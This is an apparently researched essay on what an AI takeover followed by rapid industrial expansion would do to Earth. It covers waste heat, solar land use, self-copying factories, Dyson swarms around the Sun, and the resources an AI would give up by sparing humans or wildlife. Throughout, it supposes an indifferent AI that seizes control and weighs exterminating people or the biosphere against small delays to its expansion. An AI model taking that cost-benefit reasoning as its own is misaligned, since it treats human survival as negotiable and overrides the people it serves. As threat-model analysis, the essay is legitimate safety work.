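The phrase is therefore physically reasonable but misleading about timing. Wildlife would die much sooner, when the land and the surface of the sea overheated, and the deep sea might still be cold after most of the animals above it had died. Warming the top 100 metres of the ocean by 1 K takes about 1.5×10²³ joules. Industry at a thousand times today's level would release four times that much heat in a year.

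### Where the power comes from

Waste heat would be the main danger only if the AI ran on fusion, a vast amount of fission, or sunlight beamed down from space. These sources add heat that Earth would not otherwise have received, and they could sustain the higher levels of industry. Burning fossil fuels also adds heat, but known reserves hold only about 4×10²² joules, which industry using power equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would exhaust in little more than a year. Greenhouse gases now warm the planet nearly 70 times as strongly as the heat from all human energy use, so an AI that relied on fossil fuels would change the climate through its emissions long before its waste heat did.

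Solar panels on the ground mostly collect energy that the planet would have absorbed anyway. For this reason, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power for computing thermodynamically safe. Balbi and Lingam note that dark panels also absorb light that the ground would have reflected. In their formula, perfectly black panels heat the planet by 0.3 watts for every watt they collect, because Earth reflects 30 percent of its sunlight. This figure is probably too high, since clouds do much of the reflecting and the ground reflects only about 12 percent on average. Panels would add more heat over pale desert than over dark ocean. But if an AI covered the whole planet in black panels and removed the clouds, Earth would absorb all 340 watts of sunlight per square metre, well above every published estimate of the ceiling.

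The larger problem with ground-level solar is space. Averaged over night, weather and low sun, each square metre of ground receives about 185 watts of sunlight, and a panel that converts a fifth of it yields 37 watts. The table applies this figure to panels laid edge to edge.

| Power from panels on the ground | Area needed |
|---|---|
| Today's energy use | 540,000 km², about the size of France |
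| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 32 million km², more than Africa |
| 275 times today's energy use | all the land on Earth |
| A thousand times today's energy use | slightly more than the planet's whole surface |

An AI limited to solar panels on land would run out of room after eight doublings of energy use, which is about the point at which waste heat would become deadly if it used other energy sources. By then, its panels would have shaded nearly every forest and grassland. Panels twice as efficient would allow one more doubling. The AI could also cover the sea with floating panels, but these would block light from the plankton below.

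Mining and pollution would also harm wildlife, whatever the source of power. People extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of rock, fuel and crops a year. If extraction grew a thousandfold along with energy use, it would be like stripping a quarter of a metre of rock from all the land on Earth every year. This is only a rough guide, because an AI might use materials far more carefully than people do. But machines don't breathe air or drink from rivers, so an indifferent AI would clean up acid, dust or toxic metals only when they interfered with its equipment.

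Heat would eventually be a nuisance to the AI too, because hot surroundings make electronics harder to cool. That would not protect wildlife, since many machines work at temperatures that would kill a mammal. Balbi and Lingam mention that the AI might also keep its factories cool by reducing the sunlight that reaches Earth. To balance a thousandfold increase in industry, it would have to block about a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, leaving plants with that much less light to grow.

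### How many years to each level?

Balbi and Lingam assume that energy use grows at a fixed percentage every year and that Earth's reflectivity stays the same. At about 1 percent growth a year, they find that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable less than 1,000 years after industrialisation begins. Human energy use is growing at roughly that rate. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity demand rose 3 percent in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand. Total demand therefore grew by about 1.3 percent, a rate that would double it in 53 years.

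An AI takeover could be followed by much faster growth. People have to staff today's factories, and a factory cannot produce more people. Robots that build robots would remove this limit. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, expect such an expansion in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Individual workers and firms would perform more like the best ones do now, and office workers would move into manual jobs.
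2. Robots replace human labour, and factories, machines and robots together copy themselves about once a year using present physical technology.
3. Microscopic machines build things much faster.

For the second stage, *The industrial explosion* notes that US manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their plant and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might cut this to about one year. The paper uses animals to estimate the fastest growth in the third stage, since a population of rats can double in six weeks and fruit flies in days. One reader objected that animals are a strange upper limit, since nothing suggests that evolution found the fastest possible way to reproduce. David Manheim thought the paper had underestimated the first stage as well, because the best workers may be many times better than the average.

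Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure from more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates the fastest the economy could grow if machines did all the work and almost all the output went into more machines. It would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changes the result, because they make up so little of total output. Binder assumes no superintelligence and no new technology, so he may underestimate growth in the case discussed here.

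These rates give very different timetables. The table assumes that energy use starts from humanity's present total and grows at the same rate as output. The solar power row is based on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which reports that installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976, or about a doubling every three years.

| Rate of growth | Time to double | To 1% of absorbed sunlight | To a thousand times today's use | To 4.4×10¹⁷ watts |
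|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy demand in 2025 | 53 years | 315 years | 530 years | 770 years |
| Solar capacity since 1976 | 3 years | 18 years | 30 years | 43 years |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | 2 years | 12 years | 20 years | 29 years |
| Self-copying factories | 1 year | 6 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| A rat population | 6 weeks | 8 months | 14 months | 20 months |

Growth would probably start more slowly than the last three rows imply. Binder expects electricity generation to take four years to double the first time and two years the second, which adds about three or four years to the row for self-copying factories. The autonomous part of the economy would also start much smaller than the whole. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average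 of 55 gigawatts, or about 0.3 percent of humanity's energy use. It projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, nearly one doubling in five years. At that rate, data centres alone would take about 75 years to reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight.

### Shortages and the move to orbit

The IEA's forecast for the whole economy is far lower than Binder's, with AI-driven economic growth raising world energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4 percent. The two forecasts don't really conflict, because the IEA is modelling AI that makes existing businesses more productive, while Binder is modelling the complete replacement of human labour. But the IEA's evidence about shortages is relevant to both. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and chip packaging as bottlenecks for data centres.

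Robot production also has bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts production of humanoid robots at about 16,000 in 2025. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but the average doubling time across all kinds of robot is closer to three years. The main bottleneck is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement at a joint. Present supplies would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is about 30 times 2025 output, or five doublings. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond.

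Shortages like these can delay growth for years without stopping it, since a company that runs short of gears can build another gear factory. Shortages of scarce elements are harder to solve. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and known reserves are around a billion tonnes. At a thousand times the current rate of mining, those reserves would last about two weeks. An AI would have to replace copper with common metals such as aluminium, mine much poorer rock, or mine asteroids. Binder answers that mining is only about 1 percent of economic output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow growth. This argument is convincing for the first few doublings but much less certain for the tenth, because the data describe an economy that has never had to work without its usual materials.

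Binder also considers tasks that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. Regulation might slow the expansion while humans were still in charge, but he thinks some country would always be tempted to allow it.

The best hope for wildlife may be that industry moves off Earth early. Balbi and Lingam list expansion into space as one of three paths for a growing technological species, along with extinction and an end to growth. Zhu and Zhu recommend moving data centres off Earth to keep their heat away from the biosphere, which they note Elon Musk has also proposed. They warn that machines are hard to cool in space, because heat can escape through a vacuum only as radiation. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 900 watts per square metre, counting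 both sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator. A radiator that size would be awkward for a human company to build, but may not be for an AI with self-copying factories.

Zhu and Zhu also point out that rocket launches release heat, which an orbiting data centre has to offset by running long enough. The launch heat looks small. A large methane-fuelled rocket burns about ten tonnes of methane for every tonne it puts into orbit, which releases 5.5×10¹¹ joules. If each kilogram in orbit ran 100 watts of computing that would otherwise have added heat on the ground, it would offset the launch heat in about two months. Exhaust gases and the factories that build the rockets would do further damage.

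How much of Earth's wildlife survived would depend on when the AI moved most new construction to orbit. If it did so by the fifth or sixth doubling of industry's energy use, waste heat would warm Earth by no more than a couple of degrees, and many ecosystems might survive if mining and solar panels left them room. With yearly doublings, waiting another four years would raise energy use on the ground to about a thousand times today's level. Even an AI that cared nothing for wildlife would have reasons to go to space early, but it might keep expanding on Earth at the same time, since factories on the ground could help build the first ones in orbit.

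## What would a Dyson swarm do to Earth?

An AI that moved its industry into space would stop adding to the heat at Earth's surface, but it could then build enough solar collectors to cut off Earth's sunlight. How dark and cold Earth became would depend on where the collectors were and where they sent their waste heat.

### Dyson's proposal

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Freeman Dyson asked what signs of alien life astronomers should look for. He argued that a growing civilisation would be limited only by its supplies of matter and energy. In a solar system like ours, it might eventually use a mass equal to Jupiter's and the Sun's whole output. At 1 percent growth a year, industry would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would need as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's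 distance from the Sun, the material would form a layer two or three metres thick, enough for living space and machinery. Dyson later explained that he meant a swarm of separate objects, because a rigid shell would not hold together.

Dyson pointed out that a swarm would hide its star's light but radiate the same amount of energy as infrared, which is why he suggested searching for infrared sources. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (Amiri, 2026) shows that this holds for spheres of different sizes, since a larger sphere is cooler but still radiates the star's full output. Predictions that a Dyson swarm would freeze Earth often don't account for this radiation.

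### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for building a Dyson swarm comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The paper examines whether humanity could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, using the swarm to power the launches. It doesn't discuss what the swarm would do to Earth.

Their plan is to mine Mercury and turn the material into mirrors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. The mirrors concentrate sunlight on engines or solar cells, which beam power back to the planet to run more mining. If half of Mercury's mass went into mirrors, there would be 3.9 kilograms for every square metre of a complete sphere, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The schedule rests on five assumptions:

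- Mercury receives a third of the energy that the collectors intercept.
- Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the available energy lifts material off the planet. The rest goes into processing it or is wasted.
- Turning the material into collectors and putting them in place takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable.

The scenario assumes that machines do all the work, including building more machines. On its assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of it disappearing in the last four years.

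Growth is fast because each mirror quickly collects as much energy as it took to make. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, or 90 million once the other uses of energy are included. That kilogram provides about an eighth of a square metre of mirror, which delivers nearly 400 watts and so supplies 90 million joules in under three days. The five-year processing time therefore limits growth far more than energy does. On the same assumptions, cutting that time to six months would shorten the whole job to about five years.

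With the five-year delay, the swarm's area eventually doubles about every eight months, and the swarm is finished about five years after the last of Mercury has been lifted. The table shows roughly how much sunlight the swarm would block if the AI spread the collectors evenly and left no gap for Earth.

| Years since construction began | Direct sunlight blocked |
|---|---|
| 31 | under 1% |
| 32 | 2% |
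| 33 | 4% |
| 34 | 13% |
| 35 | 35% |
| 36 | 100% |

In Drescher's account of the same plan, most of the dimming happens in the last two or three years before Mercury is gone. That matches the rate at which material leaves the planet, but the collectors would not be in place until five years later. Either way, people on Earth would notice little for three decades, and half of the sunlight would disappear in the last eight months.

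Heat may matter more than Armstrong and Sandberg allow. They argue that the details hardly matter, because any plan with this kind of feedback would finish after a few cycles. But on their figures, the mining would release about 1.6×10³¹ joules that don't go into lifting, mostly in the last four years. If all of that energy had to escape from Mercury's surface, the surface would reach about 13,000 K, more than twice as hot as the Sun's. The AI could do most of the processing in orbit, where it could spread out its radiators. Even then, if the launchers wasted only a tenth of their energy, keeping the surface below 1,000 K would make the mining take about 1,500 years, unless the AI found some other way to remove the heat.

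A lighter design would avoid the problem. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest each mirror would probably be a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on stiffer supports. The iron film for a complete sphere would weigh about 3×10²⁰ kilograms, a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Gravity on Ceres is so weak that lifting material off it takes little energy. Sandberg has since said he prefers foil collectors like these, which would use only the largest asteroids and leave Mercury intact. Thirty years is therefore a reasonable illustration, but the true time could be much shorter or longer.

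### Dark, but not necessarily frozen

Once complete, the swarm would block all of Earth's direct sunlight, but it would have to radiate the energy it collects as waste heat. Once its temperature was steady, it would give off as much energy as the Sun. Drescher concludes that Earth's surface would freeze within months and the oceans over centuries, but this is what would happen if the Sun's energy stopped reaching Earth.

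If the swarm orbited at Mercury's distance from the Sun, its outside would be about 630 K (360 °C), too cool to glow visibly. From Earth it would look like a black disc nearly 90 times as wide as the Sun appears now. Earth would receive about as much energy from it as it now gets from sunlight, but all of it would be infrared.

Without a climate model, Earth's temperature in these conditions can only be estimated roughly. The planet reflects 30 percent of sunlight but would reflect much less infrared, so it could absorb almost all of the 340 watts per square metre arriving from the swarm. With no greenhouse effect, that would keep it at an average of about 5 °C, compared with 15 °C today. The greenhouse effect depends on sunlight passing through the air and heating the ground. It would be weak under the swarm, because water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of the infrared on the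 way down. Some would still reach the ground, so the average might be higher than 5 °C. This estimate suggests a cool, dark planet with open water in many places. Plants would still die, because they can't photosynthesise with infrared.

Earth would become much colder if the heat went somewhere else. The AI might beam power to computers in the outer solar system, since computing takes less energy at low temperatures. If a third of the Sun's output left this way and none of the resulting heat came back, Earth's average temperature would be −22 °C by the same estimate. The AI could also point its radiators away from Earth's orbital plane, or store energy in fuel, though storing the Sun's whole output would soon take an enormous amount of fuel. Earth would freeze as Drescher describes only if one of these arrangements removed nearly all the heat.

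### The trouble with a gap

Leaving a gap in the swarm to spare Earth would give the planet its normal sunlight plus nearly as much energy again, as infrared from the rest of the swarm.

Even if Earth reflected 30 percent of the infrared, as it does with sunlight, it would absorb about 478 watts per square metre instead of 239. The equation for waste heat gives 55 K of warming before feedbacks. The total is also far above 282 watts per square metre, the limit beyond which Goldblatt and colleagues calculated a runaway greenhouse would occur. Their models assume that the heat arrives as sunlight, however, and air warmed from above might radiate somewhat more. A gap alone would probably still leave Earth hot enough to kill the biosphere.

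A small swarm with a gap would be less dangerous. If it captured 1 percent of the Sun's light, it would send Earth up to 3.4 watts per square metre of extra heat, enough for about 1 K of warming before feedbacks. At 7 percent, the extra heat would be around 24 watts per square metre. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* uses a three-dimensional model in which a runaway greenhouse begins at roughly that level. A swarm that doubled every eight months would pass 7 percent about two and a half years before it was complete.

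To keep Earth at its present temperature, the AI would have to block the swarm's heat as well as let sunlight through. It could use a reflective screen about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where the gravity of the Sun and Earth would let the screen stay between them with little steering. The screen would have to hide the swarm's entire hot disc, except for a hole to let sunlight through. Its area would be about 3×10⁻⁵ of the swarm's, so it would be a minor project for an AI that had built the swarm. But the AI would have to want to build it, and people who argue that sparing Earth needs only a gap in the swarm usually leave out the screen.

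### How large would the gap be?

The usual figure for the gap, 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm, treats the Sun as a point, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. For everyone on Earth's daylit side to see the whole Sun, the gap must let through every straight line between the Sun's disc and Earth's.

Together these lines form a cone that narrows from the Sun's radius of 696,000 kilometres to Earth's radius of 6,400. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 38.7 percent of Earth's, so the cone's radius there is:

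h = 0.613 × 696,000 + 0.387 × 6,400 ≈ 429,000 km

The gap would therefore be about 860,000 kilometres across, more than twice the distance from Earth to the Moon. Dividing its area by that of a sphere with Mercury's orbital radius, r = 5.79×10⁷ km, gives:

πh² / 4πr² = (h / 2r)² ≈ 1.4×10⁻⁵

This gap would have to follow Earth around the Sun. A band that stayed clear all year would cover h / r, or about 0.7 percent of the sphere. The table compares these results with Drescher's, which were calculated with the Sun as a point.

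| Opening in the swarm | Sun as a point (Drescher) | Sun as a disc |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that follows Earth | about 5×10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4×10⁻⁵ |
| Band that stays clear all year | about 4×10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |

If the AI used the smaller gap, only a tiny patch of the Sun would be visible from any one place on Earth at a time. Daylight would be about one thirty-thousandth of its normal strength, roughly as bright as a dozen full moons.

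The smaller figure is still correct for the energy that Earth itself would use. Most of the light passing through the larger gap would miss Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. If the AI built and steered this second layer, it would lose little more than the sunlight that reaches Earth. Without the layer, it would lose about 30,000 times as much, which is still less than one part in 70,000 of the Sun's output.

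A band along the plane of Earth's orbit would be hard to keep permanently clear. The plane of any orbit around the Sun passes through the Sun's centre, so every orbiting collector crosses Earth's orbital plane twice on each circuit. The band could stay clear only if the collectors did not orbit. Collectors made of very light foil could avoid orbiting, because the pressure of sunlight can hold them up against the Sun's gravity, but they would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre, including any equipment.

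Heavier collectors could turn edge-on whenever they passed in front of the Sun as seen from Earth. One orbiting at Mercury's distance in the same plane as Earth would do this about every 116 days, for up to seven hours at a time. Turning the collectors would be a modest inconvenience, but the arrangement would need constant upkeep. Drescher notes that a swarm designed to spare Earth could gradually block its sunlight as collectors failed and drifted. An AI that had lost interest in Earth could also darken it by no longer turning the collectors.

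### Artificial daylight

The AI could also close the gap and light Earth with lamps in space. Replacing all the sunlight that reaches Earth would take 1.7×10¹⁷ watts of light. If the swarm turned a third of the sunlight it caught into usable power, and the lamps turned half of that into light, the AI would need to set aside about 10¹⁸ watts of sunlight. That is less than three billionths of the Sun's output, and about a five-thousandth of what would escape through a simple gap.

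Lamps could use even less energy if they gave out only the wavelengths that plants use, which make up a little less than half of the energy in sunlight. Some of the swarm's infrared could then supply the missing heat. The AI would still have to block most of the infrared, because Earth would overheat if it absorbed all of it as well as the lamplight.

Copying sunlight closely enough would be difficult. Many plants flower according to the length of the day, and some birds and insects navigate by the Sun. The lamps would have to reproduce seasons, twilight and the Sun's position in the sky, or the AI would have to accept losing species that rely on them. A power failure would also darken the whole Earth immediately. A gap in the swarm would give Earth real sunlight without these problems, so lamps would appeal mainly to an AI that wanted to keep life on Earth but didn't mind changing it.

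### Collectors beyond Earth's orbit

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), Peters, a solar-energy researcher at Forschungszentrum Jülich, examined whether people could build one from solar panels and still live on Earth. He told pv magazine that he had found nothing on the idea in the scientific literature.

He calculated the temperature of a sphere at different distances by balancing the energy it absorbs against the energy it radiates. The solar cells absorb part of the light, and a black outer layer helps to shed heat, because solar cells become less efficient as they warm up. At Earth's distance, the sphere would be at about 400 K and could turn at most a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, panels closer to the Sun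 would be too hot to work well or would take too much of Earth's light.

A complete sphere farther out would work better but would warm Earth by 140 K. Earth would still receive direct sunlight, along with infrared from the sphere from every direction, including the night sky. A simple calculation for a black shell just outside Earth's orbit gives nearly the same figure. The shell would be at about 394 K, and its radiation, added to sunlight, would raise the temperature of a black planet from 278 K to 416 K. A larger shell would be cooler and warm Earth less, but at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, the same calculation still gives nearly 50 K of warming.

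Peters proposes a partial swarm at that distance, covering 22 percent of the sphere. It would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity, or 15.6×10²⁴ watts, nearly 800 billion times humanity's present energy use. Earth would warm by less than 3 K. pv magazine relied on this result when it stated that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life, but the statement doesn't hold for a complete sphere.

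The 3 K estimate may be too low. Peters says conservation of energy is enough to settle all the relevant questions, which suggests he didn't model feedbacks such as extra water vapour. Warming of 3 K would damage many ecosystems, as global warming already does. Peters says the builders would need a way to control the planet's temperature.

The swarm would contain 1.3×10²³ kilograms of silicon, which is nearly twice the mass of the Moon and roughly equal to all the silicon in Mars. Spread over the swarm's area, it would form a layer about a fifth of a millimetre thick, similar to the wafers in ordinary solar panels. An AI that could make cells a hundredth as thick would need only 1.3×10²¹ kilograms.

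With Peters's design, an AI could obtain a vast amount of energy without making Earth uninhabitable, but an indifferent AI would probably build somewhere else. A complete sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun has 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance, so it would take far more material to catch the same light. An AI would use the extra material only if it wanted to protect Earth or had its own reasons for keeping its equipment cool.

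### Dismantling Earth or the Sun

The swarm wouldn't require Earth's material. Foil collectors would need much less mass than Mercury contains, and Mercury is only about 0.01 percent of the planets' total mass. But an AI might want matter for other things, and Earth contains about half the rock and metal in the four inner planets. Earth's share of the solar system's useful solids would therefore be far larger than its share of sunlight, at least until the AI could mine the giant planets or the Sun.

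Lifting all of Earth's material out of its gravity would take about 2.5×10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in eight days. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency assumptions, a complete swarm could supply that energy in about seven and a half months. Heat would again make the work much slower. If the launchers wasted a tenth of their energy and the surface stayed below 1,000 K, dismantling Earth would take about 30,000 years. Keeping the warming below 1 K, not counting climate feedbacks, would take more than 500 million years. An AI in any hurry would kill everything on the surface near the start of the project, while almost all of the planet remained.

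The Sun is a much larger source of material, with more than 99 percent of the solar system's mass. It also uses up hydrogen that an AI might prefer to save. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) describes one way of extracting a star's material, called starlifting, in which mirrors reflect light back onto the star until its outer layers heat up and escape. The paper discusses starlifting because a sphere thick enough to live on, built around a red giant as massive as the Sun, could weigh as much as a thousand Jupiters, which is about the mass of the star. Thin solar panels would need far less material, so an AI would not need starlifting just to collect the Sun's light.

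Removing 1 percent of the Sun's mass would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in about 300,000 years, and taking the whole Sun apart would require tens of millions of years' output. An AI with fusion reactors could go faster, since fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift about 3,000 kilograms from the Sun's surface. But to take the whole Sun apart in 10,000 years, it would need a few thousand times the Sun's present power. If only 1 percent of that escaped as heat, the heat would be more than 20 times the Sun's present output, and Earth would burn before it lost its sunlight. If a slower project removed a tenth of the Sun's mass, the Sun would eventually become about a third dimmer and Earth's orbit would widen, so the sunlight reaching Earth would fall by nearly half.

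Some people doubt that anyone will ever build on this scale, because astronomers see no sign of it elsewhere. A civilisation that enclosed most of the stars in a galaxy would turn much of the galaxy's starlight into infrared, and *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* argues that no such civilisation seems to exist. This absence is more puzzling given Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation that millions of galaxies are close enough for probes launched from them a few billion years ago to have reached us by now.

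The lack of detections is weaker evidence about a single swarm around one star. The physicist Richard Carrigan searched data from the infrared satellite IRAS for Dyson spheres and found only a few doubtful candidates. According to Centauri Dreams, his 2009 search could detect them out to about 1,000 light years, a region with roughly a million Sun-like stars. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars in total. Carrigan looked for spheres with temperatures between 100 and 600 K, and Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would be slightly hotter. Armstrong and Sandberg think astronomers would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson sphere in a distant galaxy.

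The absence of visible Dyson swarms could mean that they are impossible to build, or that technological civilisations are too rare for any to be nearby. Armstrong and Sandberg consider both explanations, along with the possibility that civilisations hide or destroy themselves first. They see no theoretical reason why self-copying machines or very large structures could not be built. If intelligent life is rare, the lack of visible swarms is very weak evidence about what an AI could build around the Sun.

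## What would it cost to keep the biosphere alive?

An AI that meant to spread far beyond the solar system would lose much more from the delay caused by sparing Earth than from the lost sunlight, which is the loss people usually cite. To keep the planet cool enough for wildlife, it would have to limit industry on the ground or use cleaner and slower methods, so its expansion into space would start later. During the delay, distant galaxies would keep moving out of reach.

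### Galaxies out of reach

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives a limit that matches Ord's, at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light).

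The limit moves inward by about one light year every year, on a map that stretches along with the universe. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is three times the share of the radius:

3 × 1 / (1.65×10¹⁰) ≈ 1.8×10⁻¹⁰

That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in five billion. The table gives the loss for three lengths of delay.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost | Stars lost |
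|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 in 65 billion | about 0.3 | 15 billion to 1.5 trillion |
| One year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 3 or 4 | 180 billion to 18 trillion |
| Ten years | 1 in 550 million | about 36 | 1.8 trillion to 180 trillion |

Ord asks whether this is a reason to rush and answers "Not really." Waiting 50 million years would lose 1 percent. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster, or success more likely, by one part in five billion. Ord (2020) had already argued in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. He was writing about humanity's future, but the arithmetic is the same for a patient AI.

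If its spacecraft travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, the AI could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, but each year of delay would lose almost the same share of them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of colonisable galaxies at about 4 billion, a fifth of Ord's total. If slower travel explains the difference, the shares in the table still hold. But Ord says the accelerating expansion of the universe is not settled science. Without it, the shares would change, and a patient AI might lose very little by waiting.

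Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. At its present rate, the Sun would take about 80 billion years to use up all its hydrogen, so a year's delay wastes about one part in 80 billion of the fuel in a star like it. That is small compared with the loss of galaxies.

### Why sunlight is the smaller cost

Yudkowsky estimates that the sunlight gap would take 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. A few years' delay would lose a similar fraction, but of everything within reach rather than of one star. On Ord's lower estimate of the number of stars, nearly 6,000 pass out of reach every second. An AI could therefore give up the whole Sun forever and lose no more than it would by waiting a fifth of a millisecond.

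The two losses would also come at different times. The AI would have to give up sunlight only once it had built a large swarm of solar collectors, when it would already have abundant resources. The delay would come earlier, while most of its industry was still on Earth and its probes had not left. Once the fastest probes were on their way to other galaxies, slower growth at home would lose the AI only local resources.

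An AI could not easily avoid the delay by launching its probes from an unspoiled Earth. Accelerating one tonne to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4×10¹⁹ joules. If industry used power equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the planet would warm by perhaps 2 K. Even if all that power went into launches and none was wasted, the AI could launch only one such probe every three hours, or fewer than 3,000 a year, when there are billions of galaxies to reach. It would do better to build its power supply in space first, so the question is how much longer that would take if it protected Earth.

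Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning the biosphere could give an AI a head start, but the gain looks small. Burning it would release as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in 33 hours. Even if this let the AI start expanding 33 hours earlier, it would gain less than a trillionth of its reachable resources.

### How long would the delay be?

In a 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano gave the first widely discussed figures. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought keeping Earth livable for people would delay the AI's development by more like a month than a year, but the exact figure was hard to work out because it depended on how fast AI was advancing. If AI advanced as quickly as people at MIRI expected, the delay might be only hours or days.

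His two estimates are fairly consistent. At the yearly loss Ord calculates, giving up a trillionth of reachable resources is equivalent to a delay of about two days, and giving up a billionth is equivalent to a delay of about five and a half years. Christiano converts a trillionth of humanity's present resources into about $100 a year for everyone combined, so a billionth would be about $100,000 a year.

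Greenblatt estimated in 2025, for Redwood Research, that keeping people physically alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. This would require well under a billionth of long-run resources. Keeping people only as uploads might require about a trillionth. Preserving Earth would require more than either, though probably still less than a billionth. He later suggested that doing more of the growth in space to avoid destroying Earth would take less than three extra years, and probably less than one.

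These are guesses, not results from a published model, but growth rates for self-copying factories allow a rough check. The power used by industry on the ground would equal 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs after six doublings, and its heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C after about fourteen. Suppose the AI moved its growth off Earth after the sixth doubling, and each of the next eight took twice as long in space as it would have on the ground.

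| Time to double on the ground | Extra delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 11 months | 1 in 6 billion |
| 1 year | 8 years | 1 in 700 million |
| 2 years | 16 years | 1 in 350 million |

Greenblatt's figure of less than a year therefore fits an AI whose factories multiply about as fast as rats. If they doubled yearly, the loss could be slightly above a billionth. It could also be much smaller if growth in space were no slower than on Earth, or if the AI moved there early for its own reasons. In each case, a patient AI would give up a few billionths at most.

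### Why people are cheaper to save than forests

Greenblatt was asked whether the AI would lose much time by building its first collectors from the Moon and Mercury instead of Earth. He answered that it could leave people where they were and expand on Earth at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters. It would need to pause only while it moved people into them, and could then carry on.

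The AI couldn't move a rainforest into a shelter at the last moment. To keep the forest alive, it would have to limit heat and pollution from early on, when its industry was small and each lost month of growth mattered most. It would also have to stop expanding on Earth's surface much sooner than if it were only protecting people, who could live in cooled buildings.

An AI could easily be willing to keep humans alive but not the biosphere. Suppose it would give up at most one part in 50 billion of its resources, which means accepting a delay of about 40 days. On Greenblatt's estimates, that is probably long enough to shelter everyone, but if preserving Earth took a year, the AI would let the biosphere be destroyed.

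### Pricing the five outcomes

Nobody seems to have estimated the resources needed for all five wildlife outcomes. The table uses Greenblatt's estimates where they cover Earth as a whole, and uses his estimates for people as a guide to the other outcomes. The upkeep figures are rough calculations.

| Outcome | Delay to expansion | Share of reachable resources | Lasting upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth left intact | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Under a billionth | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, plus a heat screen |
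| A damaged but living Earth | Less than for an intact Earth | Less than for an intact Earth | About the same |
| Reserves or enclosed habitats | Under a month for people, perhaps longer for wildlife | 1 in 65 billion for each month | 4×10⁻¹² of the Sun's output for 1% of Earth's land |
| Stored genomes, scans or simulations | About two days for people | About a trillionth | About a megawatt for genomes alone |
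| Nothing | None | None | None |

The share of the Sun's output needed to keep Earth intact would rise to 1.4×10⁻⁵ if the AI left a simple gap in its swarm and didn't catch the light that missed the planet. The figure for reserves assumes that lamps replace natural sunlight over 1.5 million square kilometres, an area about the size of Mongolia, and that the AI needs six joules of sunlight to produce each joule of lamplight.

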